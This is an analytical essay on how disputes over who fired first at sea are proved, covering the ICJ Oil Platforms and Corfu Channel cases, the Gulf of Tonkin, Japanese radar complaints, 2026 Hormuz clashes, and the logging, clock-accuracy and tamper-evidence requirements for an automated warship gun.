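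To justify its attacks on the platforms as self-defence, the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks on it and that those attacks were grave enough to be armed attacks. It also had to show that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. Iran denied firing the missile and suggested that Iraq had. The International Court of Justice said that it did not have to choose between Iran and Iraq, because the American claim failed if the evidence did not establish that Iran was responsible.

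| American evidence | Why the judges found it insufficient |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images of alleged Iranian missile sites | The images were not clear enough to show launch equipment |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw a missile fly overhead | He gave his statement ten years later and saw neither the launch nor the impact, and the Arabic version gave no direction of flight |
| Fragments of other missiles fired at Kuwait in 1987 | They suggested what kind of missile it was, but nobody had recovered pieces of this one |
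| Shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran | They were second-hand, and their original sources were unknown |
| A threat by Iran's president three months earlier | It did not prove that Iran carried out this attack |
| Mines near the Samuel B. Roberts with serial numbers matching Iranian ones | This was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq was laying mines too |

The United States also alleged that Iranian gunboats and a platform had fired on its helicopters on 8 October 1987, but the judges found no persuasive evidence of this. The Vincennes crew's explanation for the fight on 3 July 1988 also began with gunboats firing on a helicopter, so it might have been just as hard to prove in court.

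Even if Iran had fired the missile, the judges doubted that it was an armed attack on the United States, because a missile launched from over 100 km away could not have been aimed at that particular ship. They accepted that mining a single warship might be enough. But they were not satisfied that attacking the platforms was necessary, because there was no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about their military use, and American forces had hit one platform only as a "target of opportunity". The judges also found the April attacks disproportionate, because the attacks were part of an operation that destroyed two Iranian frigates in response to a mine that had killed nobody.

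Iran still won no compensation. The case rested on a 1955 treaty that protected trade between the two countries, and the judges found that the attacks had not disrupted any trade the treaty covered.

Several judges criticised the reasoning. Rosalyn Higgins and Thomas Buergenthal objected that the Court never specified a standard of proof, so the parties could not tell which test they had failed. Evidence showing an 80% chance that Iran laid a mine, for example, would be sufficient on a balance of probabilities but not beyond reasonable doubt. The Court also recorded an American argument that radar aircraft had seen no Iraqi planes in the area, but did not say what weight it deserved. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a study of the judgment, concludes that the Court treated the law of self-defence inadequately and should not have handled the case as it did, partly because it could have dismissed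 Iran's claim on the trade point alone.

The demanding approach still has some merit. The United States had days to gather evidence before it attacked, and a state that destroys another's property after days of planning should be able to prove why. A crew with 25 seconds can't meet that standard. The judges also called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which supporters of strict liability can quote. But the United States did not argue that it had made a reasonable mistake about who fired, so the judgment does not settle how the law treats one.

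### When the other side has the proof

The Court had been more accommodating in its first case, Corfu Channel (1949). Three years earlier, mines in Albanian waters had badly damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The Court held that Albania's control of the area did not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because that control made direct proof hard to obtain, Britain could rely more freely on inference, as long as the facts left no room for reasonable doubt. Naval experts visited the coast and found that Albanian lookouts must have noticed anyone laying the mines. The Court concluded that Albania had known of the danger and should have warned the ships.

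A state whose drones were shot down could use the same approach. It cannot inspect the destroyer's computer, but it might use its own radar data, wreckage and radio recordings to show that the drones were harmless and that the gun fired without warning. That evidence would not reveal the gun's settings, but it might be enough to prove that the ship used force when nobody was attacking it.

Britain also held back evidence. It refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal that the events themselves did not support. Even so, keeping an engagement log secret would be a mistake for a navy that also wanted to plead reasonable error, at least if courts follow Deeks and place the burden of proof on the state that fired. The United States lost the self-defence argument in Oil Platforms because it could not prove what someone else had done.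 The destroyer's government would have to show what information its own crew and equipment had, and without the log it might have little other evidence.

It would need at least three kinds of records. Test results would show how often the gun had wrongly selected harmless objects, and whether anyone had tested it against drones that lose their control link. A history of the settings would show who chose the speed limits and automatic mode, when they did so, and in response to what warning. The engagement log would show what the sensors detected and what the crew could have seen in the 142 seconds before the gun fired.

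Such records can also defeat the defence. If the Tornado had belonged to a rival state, that state's lawyers would have wanted the reports of Patriot's misclassifications in earlier tests more than any recording of the shot.

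## What evidence do governments produce when each blames the other?

Navies rarely publish the records a court would want. After most clashes, a government with a stake in who is blamed releases a statement, perhaps with a short video or sound recording. Readers can compare these disputes by asking what each side claimed, released and withheld, and what an outsider could check.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

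On the night of 4 August 1964 two American destroyers, the Maddox and the Turner Joy, reported that North Vietnamese torpedo boats were attacking them, but there was no attack. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and on 7 August Congress authorised President Johnson to use force. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), the destroyers fired 372 shells, and the pilot James Stockdale searched the water around them for over 90 minutes and saw no boats.

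A real fight two days earlier had led the crews to expect another. On 2 August three torpedo boats approached the Maddox. The Maddox fired first, with three warning shots across the nearest boat's bow, and that boat then launched a torpedo. American intelligence had intercepted a message about an attack, so the crew had good reason to fear the approach. But a few nights earlier South Vietnamese commandos had fired on two North Vietnamese islands, in a secret programme that the Pentagon oversaw. The director of the CIA told Johnson that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively" to those raids.

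On 4 August the weather was stormy and each destroyer had a radar out of order. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, came to think the Maddox's sonar operators had been hearing their own ship's propellers during sharp turns. If so, each turn to dodge a torpedo could have sounded like another one. He told Washington about his doubts and recommended a "complete evaluation before any further action taken". About 80 minutes later he reported that he was certain the original ambush was real, though the details were confusing. Johnson announced the retaliation about ten hours after Herrick's first message arrived.

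An intercepted North Vietnamese battle report persuaded officials in Washington, but it described the fight on 2 August. The US government kept the intercepts secret and hid the commando raids. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told senators that the navy was "not aware of" any South Vietnamese actions, although he had privately told Johnson that the raids were connected to the first attack. Outsiders could check almost nothing about a night battle more than 100 miles from the coast.

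In 2005, 41 years after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, released more than 140 documents about it, including a study by the agency's historian, Robert Hanyok. The National Security Archive (2005), a research group that publishes declassified documents, says senior NSA officials had tried to block the release. They reportedly feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence used to justify the Iraq war.

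Hanyok found that the NSA had mishandled intercepts that contradicted the story of a second attack, and gives an example in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). An American listening post warned that three boats were preparing to attack, then reported three and a half hours later that they were unable to, since at least one could not start its engines. NSA analysts suggested instead that unidentified craft from another base had attacked, though no intercept supported this. They also wrote that the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed" two boats, although a field station had translated the word as "comrades".

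In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, accepted that there was no attack on 4 August but denied that anyone had skewed the intelligence. He argued that the agency had shared its intercepts widely and had told officials about the doubt over "comrades" and "boats". He added that the lack of an intercepted attack order does not prove there was no attack. That is true, but the near-silence on 4 August is still evidence against an attack, because two days earlier American listeners had heard the boats' crews talking to one another and to their headquarters.

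The two men also disagree about why a key translation is missing. Giles suggested that it was lost when raw intercepts were routinely discarded. Hanyok replied that the missing papers were finished reports, which the agency normally kept. Hanyok's argument is stronger, but it does not prove that anyone destroyed the papers on purpose.

### Two disputes over radar

Japan has accused both South Korea and China of aiming fire-control radar at its aircraft. Nobody fired in either incident, but if a pilot had taken the radar as a sign of hostile intent and fired, deciding who started it would have depended on the radar evidence.

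| | South Korea, 20 December 2018 | China, 6 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's claim | A destroyer aimed fire-control radar at a patrol aircraft several times | Carrier-based fighters aimed radar at two F-15s, one for 3 minutes and the other on and off for about 31 |
| The reply | The ship used only search radar during a rescue, and the aircraft flew threateningly low | The fighters used search radar, as is normal in training, and the F-15s entered a training area |
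| What Japan released | Video from the aircraft, a chart of its track, and radar signals converted to sound | Times and a written account |
| What the other side released | A video with brief footage of the aircraft and recordings of its radio calls | Radio recordings and a map of the jets' tracks, through a state broadcaster's social media account |
| What would have helped most | Japan's full radar data and the ship's record of radar use | Recordings of the radar signals from both sides |

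Japan's Ministry of Defense explained in *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2019) that the sounds mattered because a search radar, which sweeps past an aircraft as it rotates, sounds different from a fire-control radar, which stays on its target. But the ministry had altered parts of the recording to protect secrets, and a sound file does not prove when or where it was recorded. Seoul replied that these were "just mechanical sounds", without the date, angle or signal characteristics needed to check them, according to ROK Drop's *Japan Releases New Evidence*, a blog post quoting the Japan Times.

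South Korea's rebuttal film used Japan's video. According to the news report *S. Korea's Ministry of National Defense releases video responding to Japan's claims*, South Korea argued that the Japanese crew could see the ship's guns were not pointing at them. The guns' position is some evidence that the ship did not intend to fire, but a ship can aim a radar without aiming its guns. Japan's video and track chart were more useful on the complaint about low flying. Japan put its aircraft's closest approach at about 500 metres away and 150 metres up, which it considered safe.

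Japan twice proposed comparing its radar data with the Korean radar's capabilities and the record of its use. Seoul refused, and its spokesperson called the proposals "extremely rude". Each government wanted the information the other had most reason to keep secret. Japan's data could reveal how well its aircraft detect radars, and South Korea's could reveal how its radar works. The offer is modest evidence for Japan's account, since a government that had invented the signal would have risked exposure by making it, although Japan may have expected a refusal.

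In the Chinese case, the recordings concerned notice of flight training. The Star's *China told Japan about air drills but not in enough detail* (2025) describes audio in which a Chinese warship announces the training and a Japanese ship acknowledges it. China Daily's *Beijing* cites local media reports that Japan first denied any notice and later admitted it. But The Star reports a narrower denial, in which Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that Japan had not confirmed any formal notice to aircraft or shipping. The Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) acknowledged a short radio message, complained that the message lacked details of the airspace, and denied that the F-15s had used their radar on the Chinese jets.

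None of this establishes which kind of radar the Chinese jets used. A Chinese spokesman implied that it was search radar but, when asked, did not explicitly deny that the jets had used fire-control radar. The Chinese map did not specify which of the two incidents it showed. It put the closest distance at under 50 km, which roughly fits the 52 km that Japanese media reported for the first incident but not the 148 km for the second, which lasted longer.

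Japan's case also had a weakness. Jiji Press' *Chinese Military Aircraft Locks Radar on ASDF Jets* (2025) reported that the ministry was unsure of the radar's purpose but thought it might have been for fire control because the signal was intermittent. In 2018 Japan had treated a continuous signal as the sign of fire-control radar. Outsiders cannot tell without the recordings whether the two positions conflict. They may be compatible, because a fighter can use one radar both to search and to track, and "intermittent" could mean several separate locks.

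### The tanker and the three destroyers

The 2026 clashes near the Strait of Hormuz involved real weapons but produced even less evidence. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and a ceasefire had largely held since 8 April. Iran was still restricting traffic through the strait, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. US Central Command (CENTCOM) and Iranian state media each speak for one side in the war, so a claim by either needs independent support.

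CENTCOM (2026) said that on 7 May Iran launched missiles, drones and small boats at the destroyers Truxtun, Rafael Peralta and Mason, but hit none of them. American forces then struck launch sites and command posts in Iran. The statement calls the Iranian attacks "unprovoked" but gives no times.

Iran's joint military command accused the United States of breaking the ceasefire. It said American forces had targeted a tanker sailing from near Jask, on Iran's coast, towards the Strait of Hormuz, targeted another ship near Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates, and bombed civilian areas on the Iranian coast (Ehab, Maher and Tolba, 2026, *Iran accuses US of violating ceasefire with new attacks*). *How a Night of Fire in the Strait of Hormuz*, an account by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, reports that Iran said it had fired on the American warships in response. The Revolutionary Guards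 claimed to have seriously damaged three ships, and state television showed missiles being launched.

Marine Link reported that Iran made its accusation before the United States issued its statement, but that order does not show who fired first. Michigan Public's *U.S. military says it intercepted Iranian attacks on 3 Navy ships* (2026) noted that early Iranian reports did not identify the source of the explosions, and the news agency Tasnim at first blamed the United Arab Emirates.

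It is also unclear which tanker Iran meant. At 9 a.m. US Eastern time on 6 May, or 4.30 p.m. in Iran, an American F/A-18 fired its 20 mm cannon at the Iranian-flagged tanker Hasna and disabled the ship's rudder. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel in Gulf of Oman Attempting to Violate Blockade* (2026) says the tanker was heading for an Iranian port and had ignored repeated warnings. The Maritime Executive's *Amidst Ceasefire, U.S. and Iran Trade Strikes in Strait of Hormuz* describes the attack on the destroyers as retaliation for the attack on Hasna.

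But Iran described a tanker heading from Jask towards the strait, and a second ship. If Iran meant the Hasna, the two governments agree that the American cannon fired first, more than a day before the Iranian missiles. If Iran meant another attack on 7 May, the order is in dispute, and neither government's statement gives the times needed to settle it.

The answer also changes with the starting date:

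| Where the clock starts | What happened | Who appears to have started it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attacked Iran | The United States and Israel |
| 13 April | The United States began blockading Iranian ports | The United States, though Iran had already closed the strait |
| 4 May | Iran launched boats, missiles and drones at ships under American escort, by the American account, and US forces destroyed six boats | Iran |
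| 6 May | An American jet fired on the Hasna | The United States |
| 7 May | Iran attacked three destroyers, possibly after another American attack on a tanker | Disputed |

*US forces disable Iranian-flagged tankers trying to cross blockade* (Ceder, 2026) is the source for the events of 4 May and also reports that American forces disabled two more tankers on 8 May. AFP's *US says warplane disabled ship that tried to break Iran port blockade* (2026) notes that the Hasna was the second ship the United States had fired on to enforce the blockade.

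Each government has a legal argument for its starting point. The United States can say that a navy may fire on a ship that ignores warnings and tries to run a lawful blockade. Iran can answer that the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes blockading another state's ports. Even if Iran is right about the blockade, an attack on three destroyers a day after the Hasna incident looks more like retaliation than self-defence. But it is also hard to call the attack "unprovoked", because the American military had announced firing on an Iranian tanker the day before.

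None of the accounts of the May, June and September clashes shows an automatic system firing first. NIAC says that the destroyers' Phalanx guns "were activated" on 7 May, after Iranian boats had come close. "Activated" could mean that crews switched the guns on or that the guns fired. The Maritime Executive reports that some boats came near enough for the crews to use machine guns and small arms. Automatic modes may have played a part in the defence, but no public record shows which settings the ships were using.

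### Warning missiles that one side denied

On 3 June Iran claimed to have fired and the United States denied it, a reversal of their usual positions. Iranian state television said the navy had targeted the "command center" of an American destroyer in the Gulf of Oman. Central Command denied this within minutes, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

Two days later Iran's military said it had fired "warning missiles" at two destroyers and made them leave the area. *US destroyers flee Sea of Oman after Iran Navy’s warning shots* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, mentions cruise missiles and drones. Space War's *Iran says fired 'warning missiles' at US destroyers in Gulf of Oman*, an AFP report, quotes Central Command's reply that Iranian forces "did NOT attack or fire at US Navy warships" and that doing so would be a "gross violation of the ceasefire".

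AFP took this as a denial that the incident had happened. Read literally, the words do not quite rule out a launch, because a missile that Iran aimed at empty sea some distance away might not count as firing "at" a warship. A launch time and position from Iran would have given others something to check, and ships nearby might have seen a missile's trail. Without launch details or a sighting, an outsider cannot say whether there was a first shot, let alone whether it was lawful.

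Admitting to the first shot usually hurts a government, so such an admission is normally believable. Iran's claim is less convincing because Iran presented the missiles as a success that had driven off the US Navy, so it had something to gain from the claim even if it was false.

### Claimed hits in September

On 5 September both sides said that Iran had launched ballistic missiles towards an American aircraft carrier and a destroyer. CENTCOM (2026) said that both ships evaded the missiles and that American forces then struck three Iranian oil tankers. The Revolutionary Guards said they had damaged both ships and forced them to withdraw, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran claims missile strikes on US carrier, destroyer* (2026). The Guards also said the American statement acknowledged their operation, although the Americans had confirmed only the launches.

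CENTCOM's *U.S. Destroys 5 IRGC Tankers After Iran Targets Another American Warship* (2026) announced on 8 September that Iran had fired at a warship twice in two days and that US forces had destroyed five more tankers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed significant damage to two destroyers. Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026) identified the ships from their hull numbers as the Delbert D. Black and the John Paul Jones. CENTCOM called the claims "completely false", according to Naval Today's *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers* (2026).

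The claimed hits are probably false. The Guards named the ships but did not describe the damage, and a navy would struggle to hide serious damage to a destroyer with some 300 people aboard. The crew's families would hear of casualties, and the ship would need repairs in a port where people could photograph it. A missile that misses leaves almost nothing for outsiders to examine, so an American claim of a near miss is harder to check than an Iranian claim of a hit.

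Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they fired missiles in response to American attacks on tankers, while US Central Command said it struck tankers in response to the missiles. The American announcement of 5 September supports Iran's order of events for the second round of missiles, since US forces had by then hit three tankers. To check Iran's account of the first round, an investigator would have to establish which tankers Iran meant and when the United States attacked them.

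The commander of US forces in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that if Iran shot at two American ships, the United States would take out three Iranian ships. Such punishment would probably fail the necessity test the International Court of Justice applied in Oil Platforms. Washington might reply that the tankers funded the Revolutionary Guards and that the two countries were still at war.

### Why governments claim, deny and withhold

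A government that withholds evidence may be protecting military secrets or using secrecy as an excuse, and outsiders who see only the refusal cannot tell which. A recording of an incoming missile could show an enemy how far away a ship's radar detected it. But the NSA kept its Tonkin evidence secret long after the radios and boats of 1964 were out of date, and by the end the secrecy seems to have protected the agency's reputation more than its methods.

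A ceasefire gives both sides reasons to play down some attacks and publicise others. In May, after Iran had attacked American warships and merchant ships, the White House declined to call this a breach of the truce, and Trump called the American strikes of 7 May a "love tap". In June Central Command said that firing at its ships would be a gross violation. If Iran did fire warning missiles that month, admitting it would have put Washington under pressure to respond. Washington therefore had a motive for a false denial, but its denial may have been true.

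Success matters to both governments too. Iran gains at home from having hit an American warship, and the US Navy gains from having defeated every attack. A claim is good evidence only if the government would be much less likely to make it when it was false. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Iran's missiles had hit a ship, and that the Guards would claim a hit 90% of the time if they had and 60% of the time if they had not. Hearing the claim should then raise the chance of a hit only to about 14%:

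(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to an American denial. The early American statements about Flight 655 were wrong even though the navy had the Aegis tapes, so an official denial deserves about as much trust as the evidence that comes with it.

### What signals, satellites and sailors can show

Large merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while moving. If the tanker that Iran said was attacked near Jask was broadcasting on 7 May, its track might show when it suddenly stopped, perhaps to the nearest minute. That would date one of the two disputed events, but it would not show who stopped the ship or when Iran made its first launch. Warships often sail without broadcasting, crews carrying sanctioned oil switch off or falsify their signals, and jamming can make a ship's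 reported position wrong by many kilometres.

Satellites provided the best independent evidence about 7 May. NIAC describes infrared images from an American weather instrument that show at least two fires in the strait. One seemed to move about 6 km in 110 minutes, or 3.3 km an hour, which is consistent with a burning ship drifting on the current. NIAC thinks the other fire, about 30 km from Larak Island, is consistent with Iran's claim about the tanker. But Larak is nearly 200 km from Jask, so the fire fits the claim only if the tanker had sailed most of the way to the strait before the attack. The images do not show who owned the ships or what set them alight.

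Satellite images are also poor evidence of the order of events. If a satellite passes every T minutes, the chance that a pass falls between two events d minutes apart is d/T, if d is smaller than T. With a pass every 110 minutes, the chance of an image between the invented destroyer's gunfire and the shore battery's missile 18 seconds later is about 0.3%. Several passes would fall between the attack on the Hasna and the fight the following night. Satellite images can therefore help in a dispute about which day's events matter, but hardly at all in one about who shot first in a particular minute. Military satellites that detect the heat of missile launches could do much better, but governments rarely publish their data.

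Merchant crews may have seen the flashes and heard the radio warnings, and many of their ships carry recorders that save radio traffic and sounds from the bridge. The Hasna's crew could say whether the warnings came before the cannon fire. But they might have reasons to favour the shipowner or the government whose flag they sail under, so recordings would be more reliable evidence than their memories.

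Sound can also mislead witnesses about who fired first, because it takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre. Sailors on the Elmer Montgomery heard detonations near the Vincennes's helicopter, eight to ten miles away, 44 to 54 seconds after they happened. In the drone case, a fishing crew more than about 6 km nearer to the shore battery than to the destroyer would hear the missile before the gun, if they could hear both. They could then honestly but wrongly swear that the coastal state had fired first. A video showing both flashes would prevent this mistake, but someone would have to be filming in both directions before the shooting began.

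## What would a ship have to record for its first shot to be checked?

A satellite image or a fishing crew's video might show when the destroyer's gun fired at the six drones, but not why. To learn why, an investigator would need the ship's engagement log, the time-stamped record of what its weapon system detected and computed, the commands it received, and what it did. Another government would have little reason to accept the log unless its times were accurate and the navy could not have edited it afterwards.

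### What the log would contain

Almost every step of the drone case gives the two governments something to argue about, and each argument calls for a different record.

| Record | What it would hold in the drone case | Dispute it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Radar echoes and camera images | Whether six objects were really closing at 60 metres per second |
| Tracks and classifications | Each drone's estimated path and label, with every change | Whether the system confused the drones, and when it first treated them as hostile |
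| Mode and firing criteria | Automatic mode from noon, speed limits from a week earlier, and who set each | Who let the gun fire at such a target, and when |
| Software and model versions | A saved copy of the programs that were running | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Operator inputs and displays | Every button press, and what each screen showed | Whether the watch officer could have stopped the gun, or tried to |
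| Warnings | Recordings of radio calls, with times and frequencies | Whether the drones' operators had a chance to turn back |
| Jamming | Start time, direction, frequency and power | Whether the drones turned before or after the ship cut their link |
| Firing signal | The command that reached the gun, and the rounds fired | Whether the ship fired, and when |

A ship would have to keep its raw sensor data as well as its tracks, because the tracks are its software's conclusions and can't be checked without the data. When the frigate Jarrett's gun fired at chaff in 1991, for example, the gun's track of the chaff would presumably have looked like that of a real target. Raw data take up the most space, however, so a navy would be tempted to discard them.

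Storing the data need not be difficult. If the ship's sensors produced a gigabyte a second, half an hour of data would come to 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The recorder could keep overwriting the oldest data and lock the last half-hour whenever a weapon fired. It would have to keep the settings for much longer, because the weapons officer entered the speed limits a week before the drones arrived.

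The ship would need to record both the operator's button presses and the signal that reaches the gun. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason, using the example of a spacecraft controller who selects "Reject" while the software submits the command anyway. The screen correctly records the controller's decision, even though it had no effect. If the destroyer's watch officer pressed "hold fire" at 141 seconds and the gun still fired at 142, the button presses alone would suggest that the officer had stopped the gun, and the firing signals alone would suggest that nobody had tried to.

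Specialists disagree about whether to save an AI system's account of its own reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging AI agents' reasoning, including the plans they rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves reasoning out of its design, partly because it varies between models and versions. On the destroyer, rejected explanations would be worth keeping because they might show that the software had considered a lost link before it displayed "attack, 0.92". But a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect what produced its output, so a rerun would be better evidence.

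Existing and proposed rules require much less than the table lists. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's bill, would require autonomous weapons to record target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, as far as practicable. Its clause on records does not mention jamming, clock accuracy or protection against editing. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), goes less far. It would require states to have effective internal ways to investigate incidents, but does not specify what a weapon must record. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants in the talks wanted to restore earlier language on traceability.

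Civilian law is somewhat more demanding. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but requires high-risk civilian ones to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), this duty will apply only from December 2027, and to some systems from August 2028. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends tamper-evident logs of what drones perceive, decide and do. It predicts that without a voluntary standard, the first requirement will probably follow an accident.

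### Recorders on merchant ships and airliners

Large merchant ships already carry a voyage data recorder, which saves some of the information needed. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, sets out the requirements for these recorders in *Adoption of Revised Performance Standards for Shipborne Voyage Data Recorders (VDRs)* (2012). They save the ship's position, speed and heading, its rudder and engine orders, radio traffic, conversations on the bridge, and the radar display as the crew saw it. Similar recordings of every console display on the Vincennes might have shown whether a sailor did call up the wrong aircraft's figures.

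The recorder must keep at least 48 hours of data in each of two capsules, one that can survive on the seabed and one that floats free if the ship sinks. A third memory inside the ship keeps at least 30 days. The recorder must also log any attempt to interfere with it, and it permanently stores the make and version of each connected sensor. The international rules that require these recorders exempt warships, but a warship's log could include all the same features. It would also need data from the weapons. It would need raw radar data too, because a copy of the display contains only what the software drew.

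Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, such as height and speed, and another for sound in the cockpit. These recordings are very useful for working out what an aircraft did, but they contain little about why someone shot at it. Investigators could not learn the Patriot's classification criteria from the Tornado's recorder, for example.

### What nobody recorded in 1991

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army could not show how many Iraqi Scud missiles its Patriots had destroyed. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found strong evidence of success in only about 9% of engagements. In one such case, searchers recovered a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it. Another 16% had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot came close. Five months earlier, GAO had told Congress that two main documents did not support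 the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70% of the Scuds.

Critics turned to television pictures instead. Professor Theodore Postol studied 140 videos and concluded that Patriot had not destroyed any Scud warheads. Experts told GAO (1992) that the videos were unreliable, partly because they lacked depth and had poor picture quality. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, another analyst objected that ordinary cameras could not capture the end of an engagement at 3,000 miles per hour. Postol replied that the Patriots had typically missed by about 600 metres, which was too far for the cameras' limits to explain.

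Both had a point. At 30 frames a second, an object moving at that speed travels about 45 metres between frames, so a camera at a good angle could show a miss of 600 metres but not whether a close explosion had disabled a warhead. Better records from the batteries might have prevented the dispute.

Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders chose not to use portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). Their recordings showed that after eight hours of continuous running, the part of the sky in which the radar looked for a Scud had shifted by 20%.

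The Army received this data on 11 February 1991 and released corrected software five days later, but the software didn't reach Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, until 26 February. The day before, a Patriot battery there that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

The commanders' fear was reasonable, because a crew under attack needs a working weapon more than a good record. A ship's captain would have the same fear about any recorder that could delay the gun. The IMO standard addresses this by requiring that a fault in the recorder not impair the equipment connected to it. On a warship, the gun could send copies of its data over a one-way link without waiting for a reply.

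### Putting two shots in order

A ship's recorder should have its own clock, separate from the weapon system's. The Dhahran failure was a timing error. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which its 24-bit arithmetic could not represent exactly. The error grew by 0.0034 seconds an hour and reached 0.34 seconds after 100 hours, which shifted the radar's search area 687 metres from the right place. A log that took its times from the same calculation would also have been wrong by a third of a second.

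An error that small would not matter in the drone case, where 18 seconds separate the gun from the missile. But suppose the destroyer's log puts the gunfire at exactly noon and the battery's log puts the missile launch 0.6 seconds later, with each clock accurate to ±0.5 seconds. The gun may really have fired 0.5 seconds after noon and the missile 0.1 seconds after, in which case the battery fired first. If the clocks erred the other way, the ship was first by 1.6 seconds. Two time stamps t₁ and t₂, with maximum errors e₁ and e₂, prove the order only if

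|t₂ − t₁| > e₁ + e₂

The recorded gap of 0.6 seconds is less than the largest possible combined clock error of 1.0 second, so the logs do not prove who fired first. If the two clocks err independently and every error up to half a second either way is equally likely, the chance that the recorded order is wrong is (1 − 0.6)² / 2, or 8%. A judge could accept the recorded order on the balance of probabilities, but not as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

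A crew would also struggle to see a gun fire, decide to answer and launch a missile within 0.6 seconds. If people ordered both shots, each side had probably decided to shoot before the other fired, so their reasons for shooting would matter more than who fired first. An automatic system could respond that quickly, which is another reason to log whether the system was in automatic mode.

Ships and shore units can get accurate time from navigation satellites, which carry atomic clocks. A receiver that picks up four satellites can calculate its position and the error in its own clock, the latter usually to well under a millionth of a second. The ship's master clock then passes the time to the radar, gun and radios. Larger errors tend to arise at this stage, for instance if a device timestamps an event when it finishes processing the data rather than when the event happened.

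If someone jams the satellite signals, each clock relies on its own oscillator, usually a quartz crystal. A crystal that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains half a second in about seven hours, while one that is off by one part in a million takes nearly six days to drift that far. The IMO standard requires the recorder to switch to its internal clock when it loses outside time, and to note which source it is using. An investigator could then allow for a larger error the longer the ship had gone without satellite time.

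Spoofing, the broadcast of false satellite signals, is more dangerous because the recorder may accept the wrong time. A recorder can catch crude spoofing by comparing the satellite time with its own oscillator. Even a poor crystal oscillator does not drift by two seconds in a minute, so the recorder should reject a signal whose time suddenly jumps that far. An attacker could avoid this check by shifting the time slowly.

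An investigator can sometimes use a signal recorded in two logs to correct for the difference between their clocks. Suppose the destroyer's log records the start of its last radio warning at 11:59:50.0, and the battery's log records the same warning at 11:59:50.4. Radio waves cross 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so almost all of the difference must come from the clocks or the recorders. If the recorders add no delay, the battery's clock is 0.4 seconds ahead of the ship's, and the launch that seemed to follow the gunfire by 0.6 seconds actually followed it by 0.2. This works even if both clocks are wrong, but the investigator needs recordings from both sides.

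Links between entries can also show the order of events. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes that machines working together sign every message and cite the earlier messages that prompted it. On the destroyer, the firing signal could cite the track and rule that triggered it, and the track could cite the radar data. If a clock failed, those links would still show the sequence of steps inside the ship and help show which step caused which.

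A navy could abuse such citations by programming its guns to cite the other side's approach for every shot. Du and Chen describe a similar abuse, in which a dishonest participant issues a harmful command only when an innocent one has sent a message, and cites that message as the cause. They therefore separate involvement from blame, and blame an involved participant only if there is also evidence that it broke a duty. Their method is meant for machines that share a recorded channel, which two hostile navies do not have.

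### Showing that nobody changed the log

A navy that keeps its own log could edit it before anyone else sees it. A hash function makes such edits detectable by turning a record of any length into a short code, called a hash. Changing a single character of the record produces a completely different hash, and with a good function there is no practical way to find another record with the same hash.

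The recorder links the entries by including the previous hash in each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ r(i))

Here r(i) is the new record, h(i−1) is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Record after an edit | Hash after the edit |
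|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s: radar detects six drones | 4c1e | Unchanged | 4c1e |
| 2 | 60 s: jammer on | 9b07 | 76 s: jammer on | e25d |
| 3 | 142 s: firing signal sent | 71fa | Unchanged | 08c3 |

Just after firing, the ship sends the latest hash, 71fa, to someone outside the ship. A week later, an officer changes the jamming time in the log from 60 to 76 seconds. The drones turned at 75 seconds, so they now seem to have turned before the ship did anything to them. The officer also recalculates the later hashes, which makes the log on board consistent again. But an investigator who works through the edited log gets 08c3 instead of 71fa. The mismatch shows that the log has changed since the ship sent the hash, but not which entry the officer changed.

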